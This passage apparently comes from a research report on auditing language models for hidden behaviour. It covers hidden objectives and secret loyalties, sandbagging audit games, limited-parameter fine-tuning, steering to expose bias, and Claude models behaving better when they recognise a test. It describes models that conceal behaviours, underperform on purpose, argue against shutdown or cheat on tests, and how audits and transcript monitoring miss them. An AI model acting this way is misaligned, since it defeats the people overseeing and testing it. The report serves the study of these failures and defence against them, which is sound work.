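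No tool helped much with the models that were trained on example conversations and then given the stricter training. The best tool improved on chat by 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. Black-box tools were therefore not a general solution to well-concealed behaviour either.

AuditBench gave the auditor only one extra tool at a time, so it did not test whether white-box tools would add anything to the best black-box ones. It also included no models without planted behaviours, and an auditor could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. The success rates therefore do not measure false alarms, which were a serious problem in the audits of small networks.

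### Evidence that the auditor does not use

A tool can produce useful evidence without improving the audit, partly because the auditor may not use it enough. In two thirds of the AuditBench audits that offered text completion without generated prompts, the auditor never tried it. When the auditor had prefill attacks, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model avoided this by writing and running the prompts automatically, which is probably why it helped so much.

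A tool can also distract the auditor from a method that already works. Auditors who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but recognised an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the auditor then pursued these false leads.

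Auditors sometimes misinterpreted good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Auditors also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and auditors mistook this for flattery.

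When the auditor followed up a clue, white-box tools could help a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it discovered the behaviour in 8 of 16, after seeing features related to regulation and criticism of government that led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used generated prompts.

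Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this favouritism. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

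### Loyalty to an unknown person

The auditor of that model needed to know whom it favoured. Lamerton and Roger measured how much such knowledge matters, using models that secretly favoured one politician in a narrow set of circumstances. They gave the auditor five levels of information:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also have secret loyalties.
3. The circumstances in which this loyalty appears.
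4. The politician's name, but not the circumstances.
5. Both the name and the circumstances.

The methods were direct questions, two kinds of prefill attack, plain text completion and having the model write the user's messages. At the first three levels, none of them exposed the loyalty in any of the seven trained models. Each combination of model, method and level had only 30 replies, so by the rule of three, finding no positives in one combination excludes only rates above about 10%. But all 3,150 replies across the 105 combinations were negative. Petri did not expose the loyalty at these levels either.

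Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of replies from the three main models. The other methods exposed it in 0% to 13%. When the auditor knew both the name and the circumstances, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with these models. But the smallest model gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of conversations even before its loyalty training. So even an auditor with all this information needs to compare the suspect model with one that hasn't had this training, or check whether the suspect model treats other politicians the same way.

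Testing every combination of name and circumstance would soon become unmanageable for an auditor. With 200 politicians and 50 circumstances, there are 10,000 combinations. At 20 conversations each, the audit would take 200,000 conversations, not counting those with the comparison models.

Lamerton and Roger suggest that probes might succeed where their black-box methods failed, but they did not try any internal methods. They did inspect the training data, by having a language model read 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and rate how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating promoted it. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating promoted it. These are small numbers, and an attacker might disguise the data better, but an auditor can learn the missing name from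 a single suspicious conversation.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

AuditBench showed that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this in 61 small language models with harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted the habits using seven training methods. Because a habit that appears more often is easier to find by any method, they adjusted the training methods so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

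The white-box results still varied widely. Habits were often harder to detect when the researchers had worked them into a model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to detect when a new model had learned them by imitating conversations from a model that already had them. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. A success rate from one set of planted behaviours may therefore depend as much on the planting method as on the tool.

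*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models trained on medical questions. Several measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlated with the results of later audits, although the study did not show that realism caused the differences in those results.

Other researchers have studied behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

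They then asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's auditor, to predict whether a particular edit would change a behaviour. Claude could read the original conversation, and in some trials it could also use activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or the natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions identified the edited part as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

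This task differs from finding a hidden objective because the behaviour is already visible in the conversation, nobody has trained the model to conceal it, and the auditor only has to explain it. Still, the result suggests that tools which work well on planted behaviours may be less useful for those that arise in ordinary training, which is a reason for caution about the successes in auditing games.

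Black-box methods have the same difficulty with models that conceal their behaviour well. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried ten prefill and persona attacks on five models with hidden behaviours and five matched models without them, collecting 100 replies per attack from each model. The two groups appeared to show the behaviours equally often. They could tell the groups apart only by training the models a little further on examples of the suspected behaviour.

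## Altering a model to expose hidden ability and bias

Changing a model, as Kane and colleagues did by training theirs further, can answer questions that inspecting it leaves unanswered. For instance, a probe may show that a network represents an applicant's gender, but not whether this affects its decisions. To find out, the auditor has to change the representation and see whether the decisions change. A low test score does not show whether a model lacks an ability or is sandbagging. If a small alteration raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already.

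Steering and added noise require access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning can require less access, because some companies, including OpenAI, let customers train models through an interface without seeing the weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt these interfaces for audits.

### Fine-tuning, steering and noise

An auditor can look for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on one correct worked answer and then giving it the rest of the test. One chemistry answer cannot teach a model physics and biology, so a large rise in the overall score suggests that it could already answer those questions. But a model that was not hiding any ability can also improve, because the example may teach it the answer format that the marking program expects or, on a narrow task, may contain the whole solution.

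To steer a model, an auditor adds a chosen direction to the model's activations at one layer. If a lending model's predictions change when the auditor moves the activations from "masculine" to "feminine", the predictions depend on gender or on something else the direction represents. For example, a direction derived from texts about nurses and engineers may represent occupation as well as gender. A very large change to the activations can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. The auditor can therefore steer in random directions for comparison, and check that steering in the chosen direction does not change unrelated behaviour.

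Auditors can add random numbers, called noise, to a model's weights and repeat the test, usually at several noise levels. This lowers most models' scores. But whatever suppresses a sandbagging model's performance may be more fragile than its ability, so a little noise could raise its score. Auditors measure this with an improvement ratio, the best score at any noise level divided by the original score.

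Chance alone can push this ratio above 1. Suppose a sound model has a true accuracy of 50% on a test of 100 questions. Its score will typically vary by about 5 points between runs. If the auditor tries ten noise settings and none has an effect, the best of the ten scores will still average about 58%, which gives a ratio of roughly 1.15. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the noise setting and the other half to measure the improvement.

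### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested these methods in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on purpose. To prove that these two could do better, the team had to show that each scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not underperform on purpose, though two had harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

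The auditors did not know how many models were sandbagging, or on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking exercises, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. The auditors also had a small model they knew to be sound, for comparison. They first spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models with transcripts, prompts and probes, without training them. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models.

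| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

Before fine-tuning, the auditors were right about only one of the five models, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even their verdict on Oak was partly wrong, because they most suspected its answers on a reasoning test where it performed at its full ability. After fine-tuning, they were right about two models. The probabilities they gave may exaggerate their confidence, because to win they had to give at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a sound one.

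Yew was a copy of the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors trusted the comparison model completely but had a 95% suspicion of Yew, because they had expected Yew to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

The next table gives the results by method. Taylor and colleagues tried the last two methods only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

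| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Frequent, including Baobab and Yew |
| Varying the prompt | Missed | Flagged after an 8-point rise | Frequent; some sound models improved more than Cedar |
| Prompting the model to incriminate itself | Missed | Missed | Sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more often than sound ones |
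| Deception probes | Detected, but the auditors did not trust the result | Missed | Baobab and Maple |
| Fine-tuning on one example from the same test | Detected | Not tried on hacking during the game; later raised the score by about 35 points | Baobab rose 10 points on science questions; most models rose sharply on tic-tac-toe |
| Fine-tuning on an example from another test | Detected | Missed | The comparison model rose 10 points |
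| Training the model not to refuse requests | Missed | Missed | None; scores mostly fell |
| Adding noise | Slight rises | Slight rises | Similar rises with the password supplied |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some suspicious features | Some suspicious features | A feature for refusing requests was the most active one in an ordinary model |

Relying on the probes would have led the auditors to Cedar. They had good reasons to hesitate, because the probes also reacted to harmless quirks of wording, and the scores depended on which ordinary conversations the auditors used as a baseline. The false alarm about Maple disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied baseline. After the game, the researchers also tried probes trained on examples of sandbagging, which did about as well as the deception probes.

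Noise produced an average improvement ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. The difference is statistically significant but too small to show whether any one model is sandbagging. Models that sandbagged only because they were instructed to were much easier to detect, with a ratio of about 2.

Fine-tuning on a single example worked best. It raised both sandbagging models' scores on every test where they had been holding back, except Oak's hacking exercises, which the auditors did not have time to try. It also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging. Tic-tac-toe was nearly useless as a test because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

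The size of the rise can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points after fine-tuning, but by only 13 when the researchers supplied the password, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. The auditors also trained each model for many rounds on the same example and kept the round with the highest score, which inflates the result just as choosing the best noise setting does.

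The auditors had done much better in a practice game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, using only black-box methods, they caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on three sound ones, none of which had odd habits. A method's false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which sound models it is tried on. The final game had only three sound models, so its three false alarms are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

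### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

An auditor can estimate how dangerous a model's abilities are without deciding whether it is sandbagging, by fine-tuning it on a correct example and using the higher score. This may overstate what the model could do as released, but in a safety test an overestimate is less harmful than an underestimate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train first and treat detecting sandbagging as a separate problem. Detection still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model, or the company that trained it, was deceiving the testers.

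Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that this method may expose hidden ability more easily in models trained to respond to a password than in models that decide for themselves to underperform. A model that could recognise training might perform well during it and underperform again afterwards. The method also needs a correct example from the relevant test. Examples from the reasoning and programming tests did not improve Oak's hacking at all. For open-ended work such as scientific research, people may be unable to write a correct example.

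### Training only a small part of a model

Training a model on one correct answer can bring out a hidden ability. But many hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, are things any language model could do if asked. A model with no hidden tendency to flatter will also start flattering after enough training on examples, so flattery after training doesn't show that the tendency was already there. Kane and colleagues address this with limited-parameter fine-tuning, which restricts how much of the model can change, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour needs less changing.

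The auditor starts with a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour at its most blatant. The examples do not have to include the situation that triggers it, which the auditor may not know. The auditor then trains the model on them for about 100 steps, letting only a small random fraction p of the trainable weights change. Every few steps, another language model scores the replies to new prompts for the behaviour. The auditor repeats the training with all the trainable weights free to change and calculates

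R = (score with fraction p) / (score with all trainable weights).

If the behaviour score reaches 60 with 5% of the weights and 80 with all of them, R is 0.75. This value means little without R for a similar model that lacks the behaviour, or for the same model trained on a behaviour that nobody suspects it of. A clearly higher R for the suspected model and behaviour strengthens the suspicion.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had a bad habit that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The habits were endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping before a task was finished, arguing against being shut down, and recommending quick fixes that do harm later. When they trained 5% of the weights, the flawed model showed its habit more than the sound model did in all five pairs.

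They then dropped the sound partners and trained each flawed model on all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights, every model except the one that left tasks unfinished recovered nearly all of its own behaviour, but not the other four.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on. These seven came from a group on which most AuditBench tools had been no help. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, for a model sceptical of AI regulation, the researchers used examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. However, the task was easier than in AuditBench, where the auditor did not know what behaviour to look for. Kane and colleagues had also chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

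They found similar differences in two released models in which nobody had planted the behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. It recovered this behaviour when 15% to 25% of the trainable weights could change, while two comparison models did not. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. When 5% of the weights could change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search of prompts had failed to find.

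Kane and colleagues do not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The flawed model scored higher in all five of the original pairs, but five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 48%. The researchers also knew which model was which. They acknowledge that they did not compare the method with other audit techniques under realistic conditions, test many candidate behaviours, or establish how closely the examples must match the hidden behaviour.

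Auditors also need to choose p carefully, because the best fraction varied. It was 3% to 10% for most behaviours in the small models and 10% to 50% for unfinished tasks. For Gemma's distress, it was 15% to 25% in one experiment, while 5% was enough in another. An auditor who tries eight fractions and reports the one with the widest gap will sometimes find a gap in a sound model. Fixing the fraction in advance, or testing several sound models in the same way, would show how often this happens.

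A sound model may also learn one behaviour faster than another because that behaviour is closer to what it already does. For example, falsely claiming to have run code is a smaller departure from an assistant's usual replies than replying angrily. Dividing by the score with all the weights corrects for how fully the model can learn each behaviour, but not necessarily for how fast. Comparing several models on the same behaviour would be better evidence on this point than comparing several behaviours in the same model.

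The method could still make some searches much shorter. If it works for loyalties as narrow as those in the example of 200 possible politicians and 50 possible circumstances, the auditor would need 200 sets of examples instead of tests of 10,000 combinations. The computing would also be manageable, at least for small models. On the five original pairs, a training run averaged about 18 minutes on one graphics processor. Testing 50 behaviours at eight fractions on a suspect and a comparison model would take 800 runs, or roughly 230 hours. But after a positive result, the auditor would still have to find out by other means what triggers the behaviour.

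### Steering a model's sense of gender and race

An auditor who fine-tunes a model changes it and then observes it on ordinary inputs. With steering, the auditor can isolate one concept inside the model while keeping the input the same, which is useful for studying discrimination. In the usual black-box test, the auditor changes "female" to "male" on a loan application and compares the predictions. But a model may also infer gender from a name, a job or a turn of phrase, and the auditor cannot list every clue.

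Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested language models with about 7 or 8 billion weights on four simulated decisions: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. To find a direction for gender, they ran each model on sentences full of gender stereotypes and recorded its activations. They gave more weight to sentences that the model itself associated strongly with men or women. They then removed any mention of gender from the applications and replaced each activation list h with

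h′ = h − g + λv,

where v is the gender direction and g is whatever h already contained along it. Subtracting g brings every application to the same neutral starting point. The number λ then runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. If the prediction changes steadily with λ, the slope of the line measures how sensitive the model is to gender.

For example, if the predicted chance of bad credit falls from 45% at λ = −1 to 35% at λ = 1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. A black-box comparison of two groups at those extremes would give −10 points for the same effect. Because the two scores are on different scales, their signs are easier to compare than their sizes.

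The table gives the gender scores for credit in percentage points. A negative score means the model predicted bad credit less often for women than for men.

| Model | Changing the stated gender | Steering | Using strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

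Llama looked almost unbiased when judged by the stated gender alone, but steering revealed a clear dependence on gender. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the two methods gave opposite results for which sex the model favoured. Steering added nothing for Qwen. On admissions and medical diagnosis, both methods found differences of less than one point in most models, so steering does not always produce signs of bias.

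### Whether the steered effect would occur in use

Because real loan applications don't involve altered activations, Cyberey and colleagues tested whether an ordinary input, the applicant's first name, would have the same effect. They used US birth records to calculate the share of people with each name who were female, then added names to 1,000 loan applications that did not state a gender. All four models predicted bad credit less often the more feminine the name was, the same direction as in the steering test. The last column of the table shows the results for names that belong almost entirely to one sex.

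This is good evidence that the bias would occur in use, but its size depends on the names. When the researchers included all names that are more than 90% male or female, Llama's score changed from −4.3 to −1.3. A lender would need its own applicants' names to work out how much the bias matters.

The name test needs only black-box access, so an auditor without the weights could have found the same bias by using names from the start, as many studies of discrimination do. Here, steering provided a reason to doubt the first black-box result and keep looking.

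The researchers also checked whether steering disturbed anything besides gender. For each fact on an application, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variation in the model's predictions that it explains:

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

where y is the prediction and x is the fact in question. Credit history, for instance, accounted for 0.33 of the variation in Llama's predictions before steering and 0.34 after it. Among the five most important facts for each model, steering changed no share by more than 0.01. Stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07. Steering therefore appears to have isolated gender better than the names did, although the calculation assumes that the facts on an application are unrelated, and some of them are not.

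The results for race are harder to interpret. In the simulated trials, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, either in African American dialect or in the dialect of most white Americans. Switching the dialect changed the conviction rate by less than 3 percentage points in every model. Steering each model towards its representation of black speakers raised the conviction rate in all four, with slopes from 2 to almost 20 percentage points.

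When the researchers instead stated that the defendant was black or white, the models convicted black defendants 6 to 15 points less often. Cyberey and colleagues treat this as evidence that black-box tests are unreliable, because two versions of the test gave such different results. But the black-box test that stated race did find a large dependence on it, in the opposite direction from steering. If a court used such a model and its files stated the defendant's race, that result would be the better guide to how the model would behave. The researchers did not report a test like the one with names to show what ordinary input would produce the steered effect.

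The steering results also depended on how the direction was derived. Cyberey and colleagues derived a second race direction from texts people wrote about their own or another racial identity. The two directions gave similar slopes for three models, but for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, the slope was 19.7 with the first direction and 4.6 with the second. The two directions came from different layers of that model and had different scales, which may explain the gap. An auditor who used only one direction could have overstated or understated the problem by a factor of about four.

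### Test recognition in released models

Steering can also help auditors catch a model that behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions testing. If a language model represents that it is being tested, an auditor can suppress that representation and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic has done this with several of its own models and reported the results in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model.

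Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the effect of suppression in long audit conversations and in honeypot tests, which use invented situations to tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main finding, a modest rise in some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. Results on other tests changed little.

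Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real users, and suppression would remove a safeguard that normally works. thezvi remarks that finding out which is right should not be hard. One way would be to compare the unaltered model's replies to real harmful requests with its replies to closely matching test requests.

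It is also uncertain how much of the model's awareness of being tested the steering suppressed. According to thezvi, steering made Opus 4.6 write less often that it might be in a test, but had little effect on awareness it did not put into words. The small change in behaviour may therefore underestimate the effect of removing that awareness fully.

Later results were similar. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of recognising a test in about 29% of audit conversations. Suppressing these signs again made the model cooperate more with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and attempts to gain power. Even with the signs suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that suppression had a slightly larger effect on deception and leaving out important information than in previous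 models, but still called the effect modest.

The newest figures concern how often models recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports them from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit conversation, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognition of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The share of conversations with such a score was

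- 32% for Claude Opus 5;
- 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1;
- 36% for Claude Opus 5.5;
- 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

These figures come from reading the model's internals, so they do not establish that the model would have chosen differently if it had not recognised the test. They also don't show whether recognition made its conduct better or worse. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, which the earlier suppression experiments had tried to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities.

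In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that monitoring had found no sandbagging. The auditors in the sandbagging game found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Anthropic's finding if the monitoring mainly examined what the model wrote. But the researchers had trained Cedar to underperform, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.1 underperforms deliberately.

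A black-box experiment gives some idea of the missing effect for the newest model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 as well.

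peralice calls these findings very tentative, since they are the work of a couple of days and come from one task. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other artificial tasks, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, which suggests that its good conduct depends partly on how obvious the test is. The added line may also have worked as an instruction, because a model could take it as a request to follow the rules. Repeating the experiment with a line that asks for honest work, but does not mention a benchmark, would help to separate the two explanations.

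## Choosing the access an audit needs

peralice's experiment needed no more access than an ordinary user has, whereas Anthropic had to read Mythos 5.2's internals to measure how often it recognised tests. An auditor who can choose between methods should usually start with the one that has the best chance of finding the defect for its cost.

Suppose two methods cost c₁ and c₂ and would find a defect, if it is there, with probabilities d₁ and d₂. If the auditor uses the second method only when the first fails, the expected cost is

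c₁ + (1 − d₁)c₂.

The expected total for the reverse order is c₂ + (1 − d₂)c₁, so the first order has the lower total when d₁/c₁ is greater than d₂/c₂. For example, one day of queries might have a 40% chance of finding the defect and a 20-day code review an 80% chance. Starting with the queries takes 13 days on average, and starting with the review takes just over 20. Either order gives the auditor an 88% chance of finding the defect, if one method's failure does not change the other's chances. If the system has no defect, the order makes no difference because the auditor has to finish both.

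### Matching access to the defect

| Kind of defect | Start with | If that finds nothing | To confirm a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that departs from the published method | The published equations and the program's intermediate results, recalculated separately | Source code that the reviewer can build and run | Correct the routine, rerun the same data and compare |
| A fault under rare conditions | Automated queries, concentrated on likely boundaries | Source code and fault records; for a small network, the weights | Run one input that meets the condition and one that just misses it |
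| A wrong but plausible number | Cases simple enough to calculate by hand | A second program written from the same equations, then the source code | Follow the disputed input through the program and measure the error |
| A right answer for a wrong reason | Inputs that separate the suspected confound from the real signal | Records of the training data, then the weights | Change only the suspected feature in realistic inputs |
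| A hidden objective | Many varied prompts written by a helper model, and text completion | A search of the training data, then tools that read internal activity | Predict the model's behaviour in new situations, and compare it with a similar model |
| Ability or conduct that changes under test | The same task with and without signs of a test | Fine-tuning on a correct example, or steering | Make the same change to models known to be sound |
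| Poor development practice | Requirements, test logs, change logs and fault lists | Interviews with the developers, then the source code | Repeat a sample of the recorded tests |

The order depends on what the auditor already has and what the audit needs to establish. A developer auditing its own model already has the weights, so it might run a probe before it writes any prompts. A defendant disputing a single DNA result may need the source code from the start, because an average error rate is little help in deciding whether that one result is correct.

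### A hospital risk model

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a neural network that uses 20 facts about a patient to predict whether the patient will suddenly deteriorate within two days. The vendor allows unlimited queries but won't share the weights. The hospital is worried about confounds, misplaced thresholds and rare errors, and has no reason to suspect a hidden objective.

The auditor first runs the network on data from the hospital's own recent patients, since the vendor's test data may contain the same confounds as its training data. The auditor then changes one input at a time and finds that the predicted risk rises sharply when the recorded time of a blood test is changed from the afternoon to 5 a.m. The vendor's records show that its training data came from hospitals that took blood at night only in emergencies, which may explain the rise.

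To confirm this, the auditor needs patients whose test time is unrelated to how sick they are. One ward takes blood from everyone at 5 a.m. The network predicted that 12% of the ward's 600 patients, or 72, would deteriorate, but only 30 did. If the prediction were accurate, the count would typically differ from 72 by only about 8 through chance, so the network is almost certainly overestimating these patients' risk. When the auditor changes the recorded time to the afternoon, the predicted number falls to 33, which shows that the recorded time caused the overestimate.

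None of this required the weights. They would be useful if the hospital wanted proof that the network flags every patient whose blood pressure is below a stated limit. The vendor could run a formal verifier itself and share the result, but the auditor would have to confirm that the vendor had verified the same network it was selling.

### A general-purpose chatbot

Suppose a consumer agency suspects that a chatbot secretly favours one bank and hides this when it recognises a test. The agency should examine the finished product as well as the underlying model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

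The agency has a helper model write 500 questions about loans and savings, each worded once like a customer's message and once like an exam item. The chatbot recommends the bank in 48 replies to the customer versions and 11 to the exam versions. Both versions cover the same topics, so subject matter cannot explain the difference.

But the bank may offer good terms. To check, the agency writes new questions that list several banks' terms, then swaps the names. If the chatbot still recommends the same bank when its terms are listed under a competitor's name, it is responding to the name.

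To find the cause, the agency asks the developer to search the training data for the bank's name. A similar search was enough for one team to find the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' auditing game. If the developer's search finds nothing, the agency has good reason to ask for fine-tuning and internal tools. Even a thorough audit of this suspicion would not rule out that the chatbot favours an insurer or a politician nobody thought to name.

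### What deeper access costs

Theft may be the most serious risk. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Every organisation that holds a copy is another possible target. If each of ten auditors independently had a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

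Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

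Trade secrets can leak without anyone copying a file, because an auditor may remember a training method and later work for a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the material too commercially sensitive to publish.

Deep audits also take time and scarce skill. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to assess the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic employees also spent time giving around 15 interviews. Auditors and developers recruit from the same small group of experts, which can create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

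### Objections and safeguards

Developers object that they cannot control a secret once an outsider has seen it. A court can respond with a protective order that makes the expert legally liable for disclosure, as in *State v. Pickett*. To avoid hiding faults as well, the order can let the expert report that a fault exists and how it affects results, without publishing the code.

A protective order makes a leak punishable but does not physically prevent it. A supervised site offers more protection because the auditor never takes a copy away. How useful the site is depends on what the auditor can do there. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, and EconoTimes reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. By contrast, the maker of TrueAllele offered reviewers code they could read but not run.

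With remote access, the auditor sends programs to the developer's server, which holds the weights and returns only the results. A daily cap on the data returned slows theft of the weights. For example, 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes. Under a cap of 100 megabytes a day, an auditor who disguised the weights as results would need 2,000 days to copy them all.

The cap can also obstruct legitimate work. If each layer computes 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, 100 megabytes will hold one layer's activations for only about 6,000 tokens. The auditor should therefore be able to train probes on the server instead of downloading activations.

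Remote access also requires some trust in the developer, which could put a different model on the server. The auditor can send the same queries to the server and the public product and compare the replies. The developer would need to explain any large differences, but similar replies would not rule out a substitution. The developer might also see from its logs which behaviours the auditor is investigating, unless the two agree to limit logging.

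### What European law covers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which include some used in policing and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, national authorities get full access, where relevant and necessary, to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used for its training, validation and testing. The article does not mention weights, and it allows access to source code only if authorities need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

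Starting with records makes sense for many defects, but the second condition could prevent an authority from finding a fault that the records don't show. FST, New York City's DNA program, had a hidden routine, and neither the laboratory's description of its method nor a count of false inclusions would have given an authority reason to look for it.

The rules for general-purpose models allow much deeper access. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 92* page states that the Commission may request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code", and may fine a company that refuses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the power took effect on 2 August 2026.

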